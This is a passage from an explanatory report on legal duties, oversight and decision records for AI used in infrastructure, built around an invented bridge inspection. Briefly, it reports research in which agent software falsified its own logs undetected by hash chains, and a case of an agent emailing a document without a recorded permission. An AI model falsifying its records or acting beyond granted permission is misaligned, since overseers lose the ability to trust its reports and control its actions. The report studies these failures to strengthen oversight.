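The phrase "management and operation" suggests that point 2 does not cover AI used only to design or build an asset, although the draft guidelines do not expressly address the question. This part of the Act would probably attach no duties to a model that proposed where to put the bridge's drains, even though a badly placed drain could damage a beam thirty years later.

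There are possible exceptions. The Commission's list of covered services includes planning a road network and developing an electricity grid, so software that plans changes to an existing network might count as high-risk if it is also a safety component. AI that evaluates individual construction workers' performance could be high-risk under the Act's separate employment category. Otherwise, building codes, professional duties and the law of negligence govern AI-assisted design.

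### AI systems already in service

Under Article 111, an Annex III system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption applies to the type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If the provider first sells version 6 of the bridge model in March 2027, another bridge owner could buy the same version in 2029 and the new duties would still not apply.

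Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Many bridges belong to public bodies, so this deadline may matter more to bridge owners than the general exemption.

The meaning of "significant change" is less certain. A recital to the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates it with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An older system never had this assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Correcting a typing error on the screen would clearly not qualify, but retraining the model on concrete bridges might, particularly if the provider had sold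 it for steel ones.

The rule gives providers a reason not to change an old design. Releasing a version that finds more cracks could bring the full cost of compliance, which they could avoid by continuing to sell the old one. Owners can counter this by asking before they buy how long the provider intends to rely on the exemption.

Under Article 25, an owner also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or adapts an ordinary one to a high-risk use. The July amendment requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes. However, a provider can avoid that obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A bridge owner that plans to retrain a model on its own photographs should look for such a clause.

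### The golden thread

The Building Safety Act 2022 and its regulations require a digital safety record, called the golden thread, for higher-risk buildings in England. These are broadly residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, and during design and construction the rules also cover hospitals and care homes of that height. Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, recommended the record in a government review after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. The rules don't cover bridges, but the golden thread is an example of a legal duty to maintain a record for an asset's whole life.

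The dutyholder changes over the building's life. During design and construction, the client who commissioned the work must set up and maintain the record, using information from the designers and contractors. Once people live there, the duty passes to the "accountable person", usually the owner or the organisation responsible for repairing the structure and common parts.

The record must be electronic, accurate, secure and understandable to the people who need it. Anyone who changes it must follow a procedure for logging who made the change and when. For changes to an approved design during construction, the entry must also include a description of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of how the work will still meet building regulations, and the name and occupation of each individual whose advice the team sought.

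These rules make people identifiable, but they do not mention AI. If an architect moved a fire door because an AI model suggested it, the entry would have to give the reason for the change, but nothing expressly requires it to name the model or the version.

When construction ends, the client gives the information to the accountable person. If the building later changes owners, the outgoing accountable person must pass the required information to the incoming one, and the electronic format must allow the transfer without loss or corruption. The duty to maintain the record continues under each new owner, whereas the AI Act's ten-year period runs from the date the provider placed its system on the market.

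### The RICS standard

The RICS standard on AI took effect on 9 March 2026. It binds RICS members and the firms RICS regulates, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action. The bridge engineer would have to follow it only if she were a member or worked for a regulated firm, but a chartered surveyor who used a similar model to inspect an office block would have to comply.

The standard's main duties depend on whether an AI output has a material impact on the surveying service. A model that identifies cracks in a façade would have a material impact because the surveyor's advice depends on its output, while software that tidies the wording of an internal email normally would not. Members and firms have to apply this test to their own work, which leaves some room for a firm to treat a tool as immaterial because the duties would be inconvenient.

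Before a firm uses a system with a material impact, it must assess in writing whether AI is an appropriate tool for the job, taking account of the alternatives and the risks. It must also maintain two documents:

- **A system register** lists each such system, its purpose, when the firm began using it and when the firm will next review whether it is still suitable.
- **A risk register** covers dangers such as bias, wrong outputs and poor information about training data. For each risk, the firm records how likely and how serious it is and how the firm will reduce it. The firm must review this register at least quarterly.

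Section 4.2 covers reliance on particular outputs. The named surveyor who takes responsibility must decide in writing whether the output can be relied on for its intended purpose. The decision must set out the assumptions behind it, any concerns about reliability, the reasons for those concerns and what might reduce them. For example, a surveyor might write that the model had photographs of the whole façade except the top floor, that wet concrete may have hidden fine cracks, and that a visit to two damp areas found none. The surveyor might conclude that the output is good enough for planning a repair budget but not for judging structural safety.

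This is much closer to a decision record than anything in Article 12 of the AI Act. Random sampling of bulk outputs offers less protection. If a surveyor samples 60 of 3,000 outputs and finds no mistakes, the 95 per cent confidence limit still allows an error rate of nearly 5 per cent, or about 145 wrong outputs. The firm would need a larger sample wherever one missed defect could injure someone.

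Before surveyors use AI, they must also tell clients in writing when and for what purpose they will use it. Clients can then object or pay for a conventional inspection.

### Nuclear plants, power grids and American bridges

#### Binding rules

Nuclear regulators have long required qualified people to control reactors, whatever technology assists them. In the United States, Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls and requires one to be present at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. That operator must know about and consent to the use of any other mechanism that could affect the reactor's power. Letting an AI system adjust such a mechanism without telling the operator would conflict with that principle.

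Part 50 also requires someone other than the original designer to check safety-related designs, and it requires inspection records to identify the inspector. If no other retention period applies, the plant must keep required records until the NRC terminates its licence, which normally happens after decommissioning. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, so plant owners need to check the current wording of each rule.

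In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Condition 26 requires the licensee to ensure that suitably qualified and experienced people, appointed for that purpose, control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. Condition 6 requires the licensee to preserve records for 30 years, or another period the regulator approves.

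In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, which become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. Transmission operators must staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified people. EU law also requires companies that run transmission grids to train and certify the staff in charge of real-time operation.

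In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed without its operators knowing. The NERC standard TOP-010 addresses this problem by requiring transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm software fails. The rule would also apply to alarm software that used AI, and an auditor can check compliance by asking for a demonstration.

The US National Bridge Inspection Standards would affect the invented bridge most directly if it stood on an American public road. They apply to bridges longer than 20 feet (6.1 metres) and normally require a routine inspection every 24 months, although some bridges qualify for longer intervals. A qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take part actively throughout each inspection. Inspectors must work within arm's length of steel members whose failure could bring down part of the bridge. An owner could use AI to rank drone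 photographs between or during these inspections, but an engineer at a screen in an office could not replace the team leader.

#### Advice

US agencies have also published AI guidance that is voluntary for private owners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security published a framework on roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure in 2024. CISA and its partners have published operational-technology guidance that includes thresholds for returning to a system without AI.

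In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators issued a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. It discusses human factors, safety cases and the management of AI over its life. The paper creates no new requirements, and a plant that follows its advice must still meet its licence conditions.

Whether a document is legally binding can depend on who operates the infrastructure. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to apply minimum practices, including human oversight, to "high-impact" AI, a category that covers safety-critical functions of dams, power grids and traffic control. A federal agency that runs a dam must follow the memorandum, while a private power company can use it only as a helpful example.

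### Too much burden, or too little control?

Many businesses think the EU's rules demand too much. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based companies lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July amendment gave more time without fixing the problem. According to the amendment's preamble, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

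This complaint is strong in the case of a small company selling crack-detection software, which would have to produce technical documentation, run a quality-management system and assess its own conformity before it knew what most of the standards required. If the cost drove it out of the market, bridge owners might continue with manual inspections that missed more defects. The amendment lets small and medium-sized providers use simpler documentation, but they still have to meet the underlying requirements.

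The complaint is less persuasive when applied to deployers. Storing logs costs little, and a responsible bridge owner would employ a competent engineer with authority to order repairs even if the Act didn't require it. The main extra expense would be paying for the time she needs to review the model's output properly, and cutting that time would defeat the purpose of employing her.

Green's criticism of oversight policies, described earlier, points to the opposite problem, that an organisation can satisfy the rules without exercising much control. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but no Article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseer catches. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but general AI training did not eliminate that bias in the trials with doctors. An owner could therefore have all the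 required records for an engineer who notices only one in five serious errors.

A firm can also comply with the professional rules without paying close attention. A quarterly risk review would produce 400 entries over a bridge's 100-year life, and a busy firm could copy most of them from the previous quarter. Nuclear and bridge-inspection rules require a qualified person to be present, but this does not prove that the person is paying attention.

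Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so an authority could object to nominal oversight. The future standard on human oversight could also specify tests. Until then, enforcement will probably concentrate on what inspectors can easily check, such as whether a log exists and whether someone's name appears in a procedure.

Both complaints can be right, because producing documents costs money without necessarily making the bridge safer. NERC's rule on alarm failure may be a better model because it requires a function that someone can test. An equivalent rule for the bridge would require the owner to run the planted-defect tests described earlier and report how many of the defects the engineer caught. Regulators could accept those results in place of some of the descriptive paperwork, which would reduce the burden on careful owners and make it easier to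 identify careless ones.

### The duties compared

The table covers binding rules only. The AI Act's rows apply to high-risk systems from the dates given above.

| Rule | Who must oversee or control | What they must record | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider | Must design the system so that people can oversee it | Technical and quality documents; automatic logs under its control | Documents for ten years after market release; logs for at least six months |
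| EU AI Act, deployer | People with competence, training, authority and support | Automatic logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| Golden thread (England) | The client, then the accountable person | Building safety information, with the author and date of each change | Through construction and occupation, including changes of owner |
| RICS standard | A named, qualified surveyor | Written reliance decisions, system register and risk register | Risk register reviewed at least quarterly; retention left to the firm |
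| US nuclear rules | Licensed operators at the controls | Quality, inspection and design-change records | Until the licence ends, unless a rule sets another period |
| British nuclear site licence | Suitably qualified and experienced people | Records that show compliance with the licence | 30 years, or another approved period |
| NERC standards | Certified system operators | Evidence of compliance | Varies; three calendar years for cybersecurity standards |
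| US bridge inspection standards | A qualified team leader at the bridge | Inspection findings in the bridge file | A continuing file for each bridge |

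## What must a record contain to show who decided what?

A bridge owner could keep every log the AI Act requires and still be unable to explain, after an accident, why an engineer left a crack unrepaired. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act leaves the choice of data to a risk assessment. An owner who wants evidence of human judgement therefore has to decide what that evidence should be.

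### Why a log of events is not enough

Suppose the bridge software's log shows that crack C-118 appeared on the screen at 09:14:02 and that someone using the engineer's account pressed "defer" four seconds later. The engineer may have measured the crack on site the day before, or clicked without looking. Both histories would leave the same two lines in the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves more generally that if two histories leave identical records and a claim is true in only one of them, nobody can settle the claim from those records.

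Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions holds no permission for that email. The confirmation shows only that the chat window registered a click under someone's account. Zhao recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved, such as the recipient and the attachment. On the bridge, this would mean tying the approval to a particular crack, set of photographs and length of deferral, so that nobody could later present approval of a six-month deferral as approval of a two-year one.

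A log also rarely shows whether the person could have changed the outcome. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that this depends on whether the person had authority and enough time to use it, and a plain list of actions records neither. Some of the missing evidence is available only briefly. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, an online discussion among practitioners in June 2026, one contributor pointed out that nobody can reconstruct what a clinician saw on the screen unless the system saved it at the time.

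Logs are still useful for checking a decision record. If an engineer writes that she compared two photographs but the log shows that she opened only one, an investigator can ask her about the discrepancy.

### The fields of a decision record

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes testing whether an item belongs in a decision record by removing it and checking whether a reader can still explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, repeat the reasoning and challenge it. The table applies a similar test to the bridge.

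| Field | What an investigator could not answer without it |
|---|---|
| Asset and component | Which crack did the decision concern? |
| Input data | Did the photographs cover the whole crack, and how old were they? |
| Model version and settings | Would another version or cut-off have given a different result? |
| Output and uncertainty | What did the model estimate, and how reliable were such estimates? |
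| What the screen showed | Which warnings could the engineer have seen? |
| Available alternatives | Could she have ordered a site visit or closed a lane? |
| Person and source of authority | Who decided, and who had given that person the power to decide? |
| Decision | What was supposed to happen, and for how long? |
| Reason | Which facts and rules led to the decision? |
| Dissent | Did anyone disagree or raise a doubt? |
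| Review date | When should someone have looked again? |

The record needs separate fields for the model's output and what the engineer's screen showed, because the two can differ. For example, the model may have produced a warning about wet concrete that the screen left out. The provider or the owner, rather than the engineer, then has to explain why nobody acted on it. The authority field should point to the current responsibility table, since a job title alone doesn't prove that its holder had the authority to defer a repair.

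Brandes would also record what the decision does not establish and the conditions it depends on. If the bridge changes hands, the new operator could otherwise read "deferred" as "safe", or admit heavier lorries without knowing that the deferral depended on the old weight limit.

### A full entry and a weak one

In this invented entry, the model gives a crack a 7 per cent chance of needing urgent repair, and the engineer defers the work for six months.

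| Field | Full entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and component | Span 3, beam 2, crack C-118, 40 cm from the east bearing | Crack C-118 |
| Input data | Two photographs with a scale, 4 March 2031; last year's photograph; site measurement, 9 March; traffic forecast | – |
| Model version and settings | Version 6.2; hides defects that score below 30 out of 100 | – |
| Output and uncertainty | Score 34; 7% chance of needing urgent repair. Of 120 earlier cracks with similar estimates, 9 needed it | – |
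| What the screen showed | Score, percentage, photographs, and a warning about limited training data near bearings (image saved) | – |
| Available alternatives | Repair now; weight limit; inspect again in three months; defer for six months | – |
| Person and authority | A. Reid, bridge engineer; may defer such repairs for up to a year under the chief engineer's letter of 10 January 2031 | A. Reid |
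| Decision | Defer repair for six months from 12 March 2031 | Approved, 12 March 2031 |
| Reason | Width 0.15 mm, unchanged in a year; no loose concrete when tapped with a hammer; no increase in heavy traffic forecast | Reviewed |
| Dissent | Inspector T. Bell preferred three months because salt water drips nearby. Reid added a check in June | – |
| Limits and conditions | Not an assessment of the beam's strength. Ends early if the crack reaches 0.3 mm or heavier lorries are admitted | – |
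| Review date | Measure on 12 June; decide on repair by 12 September 2031 | – |

The weak entry doesn't show whether Reid approved the model's score, the deferral or the repair itself. If the beam broke in August, she would have to rely on her memory, and the owner could not show that she had done more than press a button.

The full entry would help investigators judge her fairly. About one in 14 cracks with a 7 per cent estimate will need urgent repair, so a bad outcome alone would not prove that she decided badly. With only 120 earlier cases, the true rate could be about 4 to 14 per cent, which is a good reason for the site measurement. The entry could also count against her. If last year's photograph showed a width of 0.05 mm, the claim that the crack had not grown would be wrong, and anyone could find this out by checking the evidence she listed.

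A complete form can still be useless. Brandes reduced sample records to the emptiest version that a published data format would accept, and they passed the automatic check with no claim, rule or reason in them. Brandes also examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under an EU law to explain why they restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so the count of 18 depends partly on judgement. The bridge owner can use software to reject blank fields, but only a person who reads an entry can tell whether the reason it gives is any good.

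### Decisions that usually leave no trace

Many systems create an entry only when someone overrides the AI, so an engineer who agrees with the model after careful thought leaves no more of a record than one who never looked. The rule suggested earlier would fill this gap by requiring a short reason whether or not she agrees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends this, along with auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. When Reid accepts 200 minor rankings together, a single entry could list the defects, the photographs she opened and those she did not.

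Failing to inspect something can also be a decision. If high wind keeps the drone away from the underside of span 4, the record should show what the drone missed, why, who accepted the gap and the date of the next attempt. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for scientific research, where missing measurements and checks nobody carried out limit the conclusions people can draw.

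A changed threshold can affect hundreds of defects without anyone making a decision about any of them. If the chief engineer raises the threshold from 30 to 35 in May, crack C-118, which scores 34, disappears from the list a month before Reid is due to measure it. The entry for the change should give the old and new values, the reason, the name of the person who approved it and the defects it hides. The software should also keep showing any defect that has an open review date.

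A system can record inaction without adding an entry every time it does nothing. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to offer help. It saves an explanation for selected decisions to stay silent, but adds no new entry while the situation is unchanged. Bridge-monitoring software could likewise keep one entry for a stable crack and add the date of each check to it.

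### Linking the entries

An investigator will often need to follow a decision back to its evidence, or a faulty model forward to the decisions it influenced. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model for such links in 2013, called PROV, short for "provenance". It has three basic elements:

- **Entities** are things, whether physical or digital. On the bridge they include a photograph, version 6.2 of the model, the 7 per cent estimate and the deferral.
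- **Activities** are events that use or produce entities, such as a drone flight, a run of the model or Reid's review.
- **Agents** are the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility, such as Reid or the drone company.

Standard relations connect them. The model run *used* the photograph, and the estimate *was generated by* that run. The deferral *was derived from* the estimate and the site measurement, and *was attributed to* Reid. If the provider discovers in 2033 that version 6.2 misjudged cracks near bearings, the owner can follow the links from that version to every deferral that relied on it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) similarly uses PROV for safety and compliance arguments drafted by AI, so an auditor can find which model version drafted a passage and which reviewer approved or changed it.

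PROV describes origins better than motives. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that PROV has no specific category for why someone chose a course of action, and no record of human overrides. The owner therefore has to write the reason in a separate field and link it to the decision. Corrections should be new entries linked to the old ones, because overwriting an entry would destroy the evidence of what people believed at the time.

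### Hash chains

Links don't stop someone from quietly editing an entry after an accident. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to write a second text that matches the first one's fingerprint. Each entry in the chain carries the fingerprint of the one before:

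h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1)).

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the content of entry i, and h(i) is its fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model gives C-118 a 7% chance of needing urgent repair | 0000 | 4c1e |
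| 2 | Reid defers repair for six months | 4c1e | 9b70 |
| 3 | Crack measures 0.15 mm in June | 9b70 | e25d |

Suppose the beam breaks and someone changes "7%" to "1%" in entry 1. The fingerprint of the altered entry is now 81fa, but entry 2 still contains 4c1e, so a checking program reports a mismatch. A forger who controls the whole file can make the chain consistent again by recalculating every fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 3d06, and that of entry 3 becomes 77b9.

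The forgery fails only if someone the forger does not control has kept a trusted copy of an original fingerprint. A copy of 4c1e, 9b70 or e25d would expose this change, because all three fingerprints now differ. But a copied fingerprint protects only its own entry and the entries before it, so a copy of 4c1e, taken after entry 1, would not expose a change to entry 2. A copy of e25d protects all three entries.

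*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a test of this weakness, with edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A simple chain exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the last event, because there was no later event to check it against. Someone can also delete the end of a chain and leave a shorter one that is still valid, so *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends keeping the number of entries outside the system as well. The bridge owner could send the latest fingerprint and the entry count to its insurer every Friday. An entry made on Monday could then be changed without detection for four days, rather than for the rest of the bridge's life.

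A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the software that runs an AI coding agent, then made the software falsify its own record in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the AI model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. All 28 records still passed the chain's integrity check.

Checking against an independent record worked much better. When Dai and colleagues compared the software's records with a separate log of its messages and actions, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The bridge owner already has some independent records, such as the drone company's flight log and the invoice for an access platform. If Reid's entry mentions a site measurement on 9 March but the hire company delivered no platform that week, someone should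 ask how she reached the beam.

### Tests of whether outsiders can reconstruct a decision

The same study gives the most direct evidence of what outsiders can learn from a record. Three AI models read the records of 140 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software. With the records, the models identified the original fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at noticing false records. The model that best distinguished altered records from genuine ones detected 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the genuine ones. Human volunteers, judging by majority in groups of three, detected 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent. A detailed record can therefore greatly help an honest investigation, but it gives little protection against someone who falsifies it carefully.

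Two smaller tests compared record formats. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined one worked example from each of six vendors' tools for tracing AI agents. The examples supplied between 42.9 and 85.7 per cent of the information that Solozobov's scheme required, and none fully recorded the reasoning behind the decision. In *Brain API* (2026), a decision record contained the answers to all six of a set of questions that an auditor might ask, while a conventional log contained the answers to only two. Both the questions and the system that produced the record came from the paper itself, so the perfect score is unsurprising.

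These tests concern decisions by software, so they don't show whether a stranger could reconstruct an engineer's judgement about a crack. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a plain log, one a log with provenance links and one a fuller record. The experiment had no results as of July 2026. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study of AI trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision, including what information the agent had, why it acted and who authorised it.

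The bridge owner could run its own test with little effort. An engineer from another bridge would read 20 old entries and write down what Reid decided, on what evidence and with what authority. Reid would then check the answers, and the owner would need to change any record field that repeatedly led to wrong ones.

### Objections to detailed records

#### Staff surveillance

Detailed records could become a way to watch employees. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the change positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded it. One described staff who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

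That example is a good argument against using decision records to set pay or rank employees. The owner can also record decisions without tracking every mouse movement, and can limit who may read the entries. Still, some monitoring is hard to avoid. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers spend and how often they correct the AI, but warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. The owner could normally examine these figures for the whole team and look at one person's only after a serious incident.

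#### Defensive writing

An engineer who expects lawyers to read her entries may write vague, safe phrases or order unnecessary repairs. Requiring a measurement or another checkable fact makes vague entries harder to write. Software can also look for wording repeated across entries. Brandes found that sample records from five unrelated fields contained identical text about how to challenge a decision, although each record had passed every automatic check.

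Fear of blame is harder to remove. Managers can reduce it by judging deferrals on what the engineer knew at the time and by treating recording doubts as good practice. If they punish the first person who admits uncertainty, others will rarely record theirs.

#### Volume

The workload objection is strong if every decision needs a full entry. At ten minutes each, full entries for 240 flagged defects would take 40 hours. Solozobov proposes recording basic facts for every decision, more context for a selection, and full evidence where the stakes are high. The bridge software could fill in the model version, inputs, output and screen image automatically for all 240. Reid would write full entries for the 20 defects in load-bearing parts and for a random tenth of the other 220, and spend half a minute on each of the rest. This would take her less than nine hours in total.

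The drawback of this saving is that if a minor defect later turns out to be serious, there is a 90 per cent chance that its entry has only a brief reason. The software should select the random cases as Reid decides them, since she may not remember her reasons when an auditor asks months later.

#### Trade secrets

Most of the record's fields can be filled in even if a provider refuses to reveal how its model works. The version number, settings and output are enough to identify what the engineer relied on, and a fingerprint of the model file can prove which version ran without disclosing the file's contents. If investigators need to run the model again, the third party that holds a copy in case the provider fails could give them supervised access.

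If a record contains confidential information, the owner may also want to publish a shorter version. Brandes's study of online platforms shows how a public version can omit information that people need. The EU law requires platforms to tell affected users how to challenge a decision, but the public database has no field for that information. A public summary of the bridge record should at least include the conditions on the deferral and instructions for reporting a concern.

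#### Reasons composed afterwards

People can invent good reasons for a decision they made carelessly. As Brandes explains, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges must review a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A bridge owner could adopt the same rule by having the software lock each reason when the engineer submits it and store later explanations as separate, dated entries. Brandes's checks flag any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

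Even a reason recorded promptly may be a rationalisation. Reid could see the model's low estimate, decide to agree, and only then look for facts that support it. The risk grows if software drafts the reason for her. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people who audited AI systems with AI agents often accepted the agents' draft reports with little change. Where the software withholds the model's estimate until Reid has judged a case herself, as suggested earlier for load-bearing parts, it could save both her first judgement and her final decision. If she wrote "repair within a month" before seeing the 7 per cent estimate and "defer for six months" afterwards, an investigator would know that the model had probably influenced her and could ask what else had changed her mind.

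## How can records stay usable for the life of the asset?

Suppose the bridge's AI model enters service in year 1, and in year 3 the engineer relies on it when she defers the repair of a cracked beam. If everyone keeps records only for the minimum periods in the EU AI Act, the timeline looks like this:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider puts the model on the market, and the owner starts using it |
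| 3 | The engineer defers the repair |
| 3.5 | The owner may delete the log |
| 11 | The provider may discard the model's technical documentation |
| 25 | Concrete falls from the beam and injures a driver, and investigators ask about the deferral |

The investigators would arrive more than 21 years after the log had gone and 14 years after the documentation had.

### Time limits for claims

An owner could instead keep records for as long as somebody might sue, a period that depends on the asset and the type of claim.

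| Legal limit | Latest time for a claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK Defective Premises Act, homes completed since 28 June 2022 | 15 years after completion | Homes in England and Wales |
| The same Act, homes completed earlier | 30 years after completion | Homes in England and Wales |
| English negligence law, hidden damage to property | 15 years after the negligent act | Any structure, including a bridge |
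| English law on personal injury | Usually three years after the injury, or after the victim learns its cause | Any structure |
| US state statutes of repose | Varies: four years after completion in Tennessee, ten in California for hidden defects, 12 in Pennsylvania | "Improvements to real property", which usually include bridges |
| EU product liability directive | Normally ten years after the product goes on the market | Products, including software, released after 9 December 2026 |

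Under English law, a driver injured on a bridge in year 25 could usually sue the owner until year 28, however old the decision behind the accident. The 15-year and 30-year periods for homes don't apply to bridges. In the United States, statutes of repose mainly protect designers and builders, and can bar a claim against them before anyone is hurt. It is unclear whether they would also protect an AI provider whose model influenced maintenance decades later.

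Time limits for legal claims can also change after records have been destroyed. Until 2022, the limit for claims about defective homes was six years. Parliament then extended it to 30 years for homes that already existed, so a builder who had lawfully thrown away files from the 1990s could need them again. An owner who deletes records as soon as today's limit expires takes the same risk.

### Formats and lost context

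A file can survive for 25 years and still be useless if no program can open it. Ordinary photographs will probably remain readable because so many programs support them, but a defect list in a supplier's own database format may depend on a program that no longer runs.

Lost context is harder to notice than an unreadable file, because the file still opens normally. An entry that gives crack C-118 a score of 34 means little if nobody knows whether the scale ran to 50 or 100. "Span 3" may refer to the wrong span if a later operator renumbered the spans from the other end.

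Construction firms already struggle to keep much newer records usable. In *The golden thread is becoming a golden burden*, King describes safety information scattered across spreadsheets, inboxes and the files of many companies. Contractors recreate some of it afterwards, and building operators chase the rest years after completion. King is a director at Procore, which sells construction software, and so has a commercial interest in more structured data, but also warns against simply turning paper into PDFs.

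The archive model known as OAIS (Open Archival Information System, ISO 14721) deals with context directly. Space agencies developed it to keep data from old missions intelligible. An archive that follows it stores each item in a package with several kinds of supporting information:

- how to read the file and interpret its contents, such as the meaning of a score of 34
- where the item came from and who has changed it
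- how it relates to other items, such as earlier photographs of the same crack
- a fingerprint that reveals any alteration
- a permanent identifier, and rules on who may see the item

The archive also has to name the people who should be able to understand the package, whom OAIS calls the designated community. For the bridge, these might be structural engineers who have never used the defect software. As these engineers' knowledge changes over time, the archive adds explanations that earlier engineers didn't need.

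OAIS does not prescribe file formats. To store data describing the structure, the owner could use Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open format for building data whose current standard, ISO 16739-1:2024, covers bridges. An IFC file describes each beam as an object with its own identifier, so the owner can link the record of a crack to the beam. Because the specification is public, a programmer in year 25 could write a new reader for the file even if today's programs no longer existed. Converting a supplier's file to IFC can lose details, so the owner should check the result and keep the original too.

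### Signatures that age

A digital signature should prove who approved a record and that nobody has altered it since. In RSA, a widely used method, the engineer who signs publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use that number to check her signature, but creating one takes a private key, which is easy to calculate from the primes. A small number like 3,233 is quickly factored into 53 × 61, but factoring a number hundreds of digits long takes an enormous amount of computing. Someone who managed it could forge a record in year 25, date it year 3, and have it pass the same check as the engineer's real signature.

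On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor a 270-digit (896-bit) test number, the second record in 16 days, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics chips running for those ten days. Current RSA keys normally have at least 2,048 bits, and Ivezic considers keys of that size still out of reach of conventional computers.

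A smaller case is closer to the bridge's timescale. In March 1999, the Netscape browser came with a 512-bit key from E-Certify, a company that vouched for the identity of websites. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, describes factoring it on a desktop computer 27 years later. Millions of people's browsers trusted the key even though it was weak then, since researchers factored another 512-bit number later in 1999.

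TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a way to forge signatures without factoring the key, which is practical against 1,024-bit RSA keys. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods.

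Organisations are already replacing older methods. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the US government has moved its own deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers, from 2035 to 2030. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that from March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, another common signature method. If a bridge record were signed with that method in 2026, Chrome would stop accepting the method for those keys within months.

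The replacements may also need replacing. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are also far from practical. The group still expects the attack to improve, and recommends designing systems so that operators can replace any one method quickly. For a bridge archive that must last a century, the ability to replace methods matters more than choosing the best one today.

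### Renewing timestamps

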